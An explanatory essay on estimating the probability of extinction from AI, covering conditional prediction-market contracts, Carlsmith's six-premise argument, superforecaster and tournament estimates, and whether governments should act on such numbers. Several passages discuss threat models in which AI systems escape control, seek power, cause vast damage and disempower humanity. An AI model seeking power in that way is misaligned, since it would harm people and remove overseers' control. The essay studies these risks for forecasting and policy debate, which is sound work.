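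People may also be unsure of their own $r$. Suppose someone thinks it could equally well be 0.2%, 2% or 20%. The average is 7.4%, so with $q$ at 0.50 her P(X) is 3.7%, although the middle value would give only 1%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by Bates, argues that averages mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain over several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control general AI is 1.6%, and he thinks we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That may describe the spread fairly, but by the law of total probability her P(X) must still be the average, 3.7%, and she should base the fair price of a bet on that. Nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that $r$ is 20%, so evidence against that possibility would matter more than anything she could learn about the other two.

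### A contract on the last link

An exchange could try to price $r$ with a conditional contract on extinction given general AI. Suppose the contract costs 20 cents. If nobody builds a general system by the deadline, the buyer gets her 20 cents back. If somebody does and humanity survives, she loses the 20 cents. If somebody does and humanity dies out, the exchange owes her a dollar, but nobody is alive to pay or collect it. She never gains, so a trader who cares only about money she can spend will not buy at any price above zero. The seller never loses money while alive, so the price would fall towards zero whether $r$ was 1% or 90%.

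The refund applies only if the milestone doesn't happen, so if it does happen, the contract has the same payment problem as an ordinary contract on extinction.

A prepaid bet would give a slightly better estimate of $r$, the probability that humans go extinct within five years of general AI. Two people could agree that the lender pays \$100 on the day someone builds a general system, and that the borrower repays \$200 after inflation if humans are still alive five years later. If the \$100 would have grown to \$120 elsewhere, the lender breaks even when $r$ is 1 − 120/200, or 40%. But the borrower's motives and the chance of default would distort this figure, as they do for Caplan's bets. The two would also have to guess what investments will earn in the five years after general AI arrives, which is hard if it transforms the economy.

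Exchanges could list contracts on the earlier links, such as whether an AI would escape if general AI were developed, because winners would normally live to collect. Astral Codex Ten suggests that exchanges have been slow to experiment with conditional contracts because refunds are a nuisance and customers prefer to bet on sports. A subsidy might overcome these commercial obstacles, but it wouldn't help with the last link, extinction, because winners wouldn't be alive to collect.

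### Carlsmith's six premises

Some researchers have tried to estimate the missing links by argument. The fullest attempt is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which breaks the risk by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The AI systems in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

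The company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Their final medians, from May 2023, are in the right-hand column. Carlsmith published the comparison in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| By 2070, given the premises above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
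| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
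| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith warned that he had not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. With stricter wording, an exchange might list the premise about building the systems and perhaps the one about a trillion dollars of damage. Even if we knew every probability through the damage premise exactly, someone would still have to guess the remaining links. On Carlsmith's numbers, $q$ would be 13.5% and the remaining links would multiply to 38%.

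The chain also ends in existential catastrophe rather than extinction. Carlsmith uses the term for an event that drastically and permanently reduces the potential value of humanity's future. AI systems might cause one by killing everyone, or by getting rich and leaving people alive without any say in what happens. Extinction caused by power-seeking AI would certainly disempower humanity, so the product of the first five numbers, 5.4%, is an upper bound on the probability of extinction by this route. Multiplying it by the probability that disempowerment takes the form of extinction gives an estimate. If that probability is one half, the estimate is 2.7%.

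Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to above 10%. If he was still multiplying the probabilities of the same premises, faster progress in AI can't explain the whole increase. Becoming certain that such systems would be feasible would have raised his estimate to only 7.9%, the product of the other five probabilities, so he must also have raised at least one of those.

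He asked other researchers to review the report, and twelve of them gave overall probabilities, from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Without the two lowest, the range starts at 0.4%. The remaining ten reviewers gave probabilities from 10% to 90% that the systems become feasible, a factor of nine. Dividing each reviewer's overall figure by that probability gives the probability of catastrophe if the systems are feasible, which ranges from 1.3% to over 90%, a factor of nearly 70. These reviewers disagreed a good deal about the milestone that a market could price, and much more about what would follow it.

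The same pattern is sharper among the superforecasters. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They were far less worried than he was, even though they thought the conditions for trouble more likely. Carlsmith wrote that their arguments had moved him only slightly, and that he was least inclined to defer to them on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He considers that largely a question of ethics, and no contract could settle it.

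The lowest of the twelve reviews came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave 0.1% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% to disempowerment. The case for power-seeking AI relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would nearly all find power useful for reaching them. Thorstad has since examined the leading defences of this claim in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), and he concludes that none establishes it in a strong enough form. If he is right, people have less reason to give high probabilities to these two links. But the claim may still be true even if nobody has established it, so a figure as low as 0.1% needs a further argument.

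### Whether long chains give low answers

In his review, Ben Garfinkel gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to 0.4%. He wrote in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that this surprised him, since he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. The superforecasters' estimates showed a similar gap. Their medians multiply to 0.2%, but they said 1% when Good Judgment asked them for the overall probability directly.

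Carlsmith gives two reasons why multiplying conditional probabilities might produce answers that are too low. First, people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Someone asked about disempowerment is supposed to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage that nobody managed to prevent. If she pictures today's world instead, her probability will be too low. Second, people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the product too much. A commenter on the reviews noted that one could add dozens of near-certain conditions to any chain. Ten of them at 99% each would cut the answer by about a tenth.

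The product can also be too low because a catastrophe could happen without all the premises being true. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for such routes.

To test whether the length of the chain mattered, he rewrote it with three premises. He gave 65% to such systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. This is weak evidence, as he admitted, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and knew what answer they gave. He also pointed out that a short chain can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

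In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected to the direction of Carlsmith's chain. He argued that Carlsmith's framing treats safety as the avoidance of a catastrophe, when one could instead ask how people reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Another reviewer, Nate Soares, similarly thought that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. If it needs five, each with a probability of 0.80 given the earlier ones, survival has a probability of 0.33 and catastrophe 0.67. Someone reluctant to go above 0.80 for any step would get a high probability of catastrophe from this chain and a low one from Carlsmith's. A coherent person would get the same answer from both, so it is worth doing the calculation in both directions and, if the answers differ, asking which numbers to change.

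Long chains probably bias estimates downwards, but both examples above involve a factor of about five. The estimates in the ten higher reviews differ by a factor of almost 200, so most of that disagreement must have another source.

### The 2022 tournament as a coherence check

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, gives both an unconditional probability of extinction and one that assumes general AI is developed. Anyone who accepts both is also committed to a view on how likely general AI is.

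The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, as Hadshar and the institute report. After the tournament, 78 of them answered a survey that told them to assume general AI by 2070. In the tournament itself, the median for these 78 had been 0.225%, and in the survey it was 1%, more than four times as high. The rule from the case of a single precursor, P(X) ≥ P(X | M) × P(M), rearranges to

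$$P(M)\le\frac{P(X)}{P(X\mid M)}=\frac{0.225\%}{1\%}=0.225.$$

Someone with these two probabilities must therefore put general AI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%. The superforecasters whom Good Judgment consulted for Carlsmith, a different panel, put it at 40%. If the tournament's forecasters had given the same answer, one person could not coherently hold all three medians, because a 40% chance of general AI and a 1% chance of extinction given general AI imply at least a 0.4% chance of extinction.

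But each forecaster may still have been consistent. In an invented example, three forecasters each think AI can't cause extinction by 2100 unless general AI exists by 2070.

| | General AI by 2070 | Extinction given general AI | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Second | 5% | 4.5% | 0.225% |
| Third | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Median | 40% | 1% | 0.225% |

All three forecasters are coherent, because each one's third number is the product of the other two. The medians in the bottom row don't multiply this way, because the median for extinction comes from the second forecaster and the other medians come from the first. Taking medians never makes a disaster look more likely than a broader one that includes it, but it can break the product rule. The superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises therefore needn't multiply to their median for all the premises together.

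The wording differed as well. The tournament asked about AI causing human extinction or reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. The later survey asked for the probability of human extinction given general AI, so some forecasters may have included nuclear war and pandemics in their answers. The superforecasters' tournament median for extinction from *all* causes by 2100 was 1%, the same as the conditional figure. If they read the survey question that way, their estimate may not have risen, and the two numbers set no upper limit on the probability of general AI.

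The experts' figures give looser caps. Those who answered the survey had put the probability of extinction by AI at 2% in the tournament. In the survey, they put it at 6% assuming general AI by 2070, which caps the probability of general AI by then at one third. They put it at 3% assuming transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15% beyond its previous peak. This caps the probability of transformative AI by then at two thirds.

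The survey also shows how much the last link depends on its deadline. Assuming general AI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. By these medians, most of the risk falls after 2100, more than thirty years after the milestone, so a last link that ends in 2100 excludes it.

The tournament's forecasts also give a rough estimate of the last link, the probability of extinction given a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Dividing the median for extinction by 2100 by the median for such a disaster gives 18% for the superforecasters (0.38% / 2.13%) and 25% for the experts (3% / 12%). These are ratios of medians, so they have the weakness just described. Multiplying them by AIRO's 12.3% for 2100 would give a probability of extinction between 2.2% and 3.1%. Someone who accepted AIRO's figure and kept Hinton's 10% would have to believe that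 the last link is more than three times the experts' 25%.

The forecasters' reasons for low numbers often concerned this link. Some argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would gain little from the great effort of killing them. Others replied that a system might use up resources that humans need, or change the climate to suit its own machinery, and so kill remote people without looking for them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that even the worst pandemic might miss some islands and isolated tribes, while AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. The post puts the probability of extinction by AI at 33%, almost ninety times the superforecasters' median.

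### Asking people and machines

Without a market, the obvious way to find $r$ is to ask people for it. It is hard to give them a reason to answer carefully, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction that comes true. For its long-run questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will say. The organisers know what everyone said as soon as the tournament ends, so they can score and pay forecasters then.

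The forecasters who were best at predicting other participants' opinions were also the least worried about extinction. The top fifth of the superforecasters put extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of the experts (only five people) put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts. If people who predict opinions well also predict events well, the lower numbers deserve more weight, but Hadshar warns that there isn't enough evidence of this link for long-range questions. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so the scores may partly measure how well someone knows the group. One participant also complained, in a comment on Carlsmith's post, that his own team had barely argued about the questions.

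The institute instead uses conditional trees to look for warning signs that would change a forecaster's probability of extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 5% probability and a warning sign a 30% probability. If her probability of extinction would rise to 12% with the sign, it must fall to 2% without it, since 0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 2% = 5%. If it would rise only to 6%, it would fall only to about 4.6%, so even knowing for certain whether the sign will appear would barely change her probability of extinction.

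The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were sceptical looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would shift their views. Neither progress in many AI capabilities nor AI's near-term economic effects was a strong crux, which is discouraging for anyone relying on capability markets. The worried group's best cruxes concerned alignment research, and the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. An exchange that wanted its prices to bear on extinction should therefore list contracts on those subjects. The contracts still wouldn't price the last link, from those events to extinction, but they would cover events that at least one of the groups considers relevant to it.

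AI forecasters can answer any number of conditional questions without a payout, but so far they have been worse at these than at ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. They also use Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations, to check answers about cause and effect. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing, play it many times, and compare the forecast with how often each outcome occurred. Nobody can replay the real world after general AI in this way, and skill at the game may not carry over to it.

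The researchers said that when someone tells an AI forecaster to adopt the view that AI will progress very fast, it just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the view implies. This is particularly relevant to $r$ because estimating a last link requires working out what would happen in a world where the precursors have already occurred. AI forecasters have also shared human superforecasters' habit of underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. The cause of this habit might also affect AI forecasters' estimates of last links, though nobody knows in which direction.

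Conditional forecasts are also limited as a guide to policy. General AI and extinction might be correlated partly because reckless racing between companies makes both more likely. In that case, a high $r$ would still be the right number to multiply by $q$, but it wouldn't show that delaying general AI makes people safer, because the recklessness might remain.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

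Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction by AI. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past frequencies, with a reliable theory, or by asking for trust in a subjective judgement. Insurers use frequencies to predict car accidents. Astronomers can combine frequencies with theory to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, which involve only physics. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither method works for extinction by AI, so they consider the published probabilities subjective guesses, although they look like measurements.

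They also make an argument about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and in a liberal democracy it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would burden the people and companies that use them. Officials could not justify that burden by citing a forecaster's number if the forecaster can't explain where it came from.

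The objection is strongest against $r$, because $q$ at least has prices and a growing record of how well forecasters predict AI progress. Freitas-Groff offers a partial answer by collecting dozens or hundreds of reference classes, including disasters per decade and disasters per invention. But he has to weight them by intuition, which Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Such methods seem to have produced little agreement. In the December 2024 survey that Hanania discusses, a quarter of the AI researchers put extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

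Carlsmith defends numbers on the more modest grounds that they communicate better than phrases like "significant risk" and make it easier to see where people disagree. He adds that our actions often amount to bets about the future even when nobody has made a forecast. A government that declines to regulate because the probabilities are unreliable is still acting as if the risk were low enough to accept.

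How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose officials would pay for some measure only if extinction within ten years had a probability of at least 1%, and suppose $q$ is 0.50. They need to know whether $r$ is at least 2%. Hubinger's figure implies that it is and the AI forecaster's implies that it isn't, so the choice depends entirely on a number that nobody has a tested method for estimating. For a cheaper measure with a threshold of 0.1%, $r$ needs to be only 0.2%, and both forecasts are well above that, so the officials could act without deciding which is right. But two guesses above a threshold aren't evidence, so the officials would still owe people who agree with Thorstad reasons to think that AI systems might seek power and succeed.

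The tournament's forecasters seem to have reasoned similarly. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction by AI below half a percent and disagreed sharply with the experts. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra \$10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI risk.

Officials can't safely treat a low forecast as a reason to do nothing. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters presumably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Their $r$ already includes the effect of those restrictions, and it would be higher if they learned that governments had read the forecast and decided not to impose them.
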